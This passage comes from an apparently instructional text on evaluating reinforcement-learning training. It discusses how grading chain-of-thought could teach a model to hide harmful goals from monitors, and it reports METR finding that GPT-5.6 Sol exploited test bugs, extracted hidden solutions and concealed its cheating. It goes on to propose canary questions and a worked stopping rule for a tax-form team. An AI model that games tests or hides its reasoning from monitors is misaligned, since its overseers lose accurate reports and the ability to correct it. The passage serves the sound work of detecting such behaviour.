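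Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees but explains what such tests could miss. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model revealed a harmful goal in 0.1% of those episodes and the grader lowered its reward each time. Only 15 episodes in a million would be affected (the review misplaces a decimal point and gives 150), but in a very large training run this could be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. OpenAI's general measure of monitorability might not change.

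Redwood notes that three Anthropic models had their reasoning exposed to graders in 8% of episodes. Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it, because training on final answers can also change how a model reasons.

A developer can still act on a measurement that isn't used as a reward. If a model's reasoning shows that it is exploiting a broken test, the developer can repair the test instead of penalizing the reasoning. According to Bu, OpenAI's guidelines include using AI agents to find and repair such flaws. Repeatedly repairing tests and restarting training still favors models that the monitor does not flag, but much less strongly than a penalty on every answer would.

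OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. These evaluations are a useful addition to a reserved measure of quality, because a developer who relies on a model's reasoning needs to know whether it is still informative.

### When a model games the reserved measure

A model can cheat on a test that has never been part of its reward if training has taught it to look for loopholes. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

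The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes a model that exploited bugs, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated these attempts. Running more tasks would not resolve this, because most of the uncertainty came from deciding what counts as success.

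A team should therefore inspect some of the successes on its reserved measure and report the result twice, counting suspected cheating first as success and then as failure. If the two results lead to different decisions, the team needs a better test before it continues training.

Wahi suggests adding canaries, which are questions with deliberately wrong reference answers. A model that solves the task honestly should fail them, so a pass suggests it has seen the answer key or the scoring is broken. A pass can also be a coincidence, and a model that fails the canaries may still cheat elsewhere. The team should keep canary results out of the main quality score.

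### The tax-form team's stopping rule

The tax-form team has 7,000 dollars left in its reserve after paying for checks during training. It also delays 6,000 of its 30,000 crowd comparisons until the policy reaches 2 nats.

| Purchase from the reserve | Dollars |
|---|---|
| 400 expert comparisons, 100 at each of four checkpoints | 4,800 |
| 100 new expert comparisons on deductions and credits at 2 nats | 1,200 |
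| A final test with 100 members of the public | 1,000 |

The checkpoints are at 1, 2, 4 and 8 nats from the reference policy. The distance doubles each time to cover a wide range, because reinforcement learning may peak much further from the reference policy than best-of-N. Experts who labeled none of the training data compare each checkpoint with the previous one, and the first with the reference policy. The automated judge cannot make these comparisons because its verdicts are already used in the reward. The team continues only if the newer checkpoint wins at least 51 of the 100 comparisons.

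Suppose the policy passes at 1 and 2 nats. The team then buys the delayed comparisons and the new expert ones, refits the reward model and continues. At 4 nats the policy wins 58 comparisons. At 8 nats its score is higher still, but it wins only 44, so the team returns to the 4-nat checkpoint.

The experts may share the panel's preference for answers that sound thorough, so the final test measures whether the public can use the answers. Each participant completes two short tax forms, one with help from the reference policy and one with help from the trained policy, in random order. Suppose 24 people correctly complete only the form where the trained policy helped, and 10 correctly complete only the other one. If the two policies were equally useful, a difference this large would occur less than 3% of the time. The team now has evidence, independent of the judgment of the crowd, the experts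 or the automated judge, that training made the answers more useful to the public.
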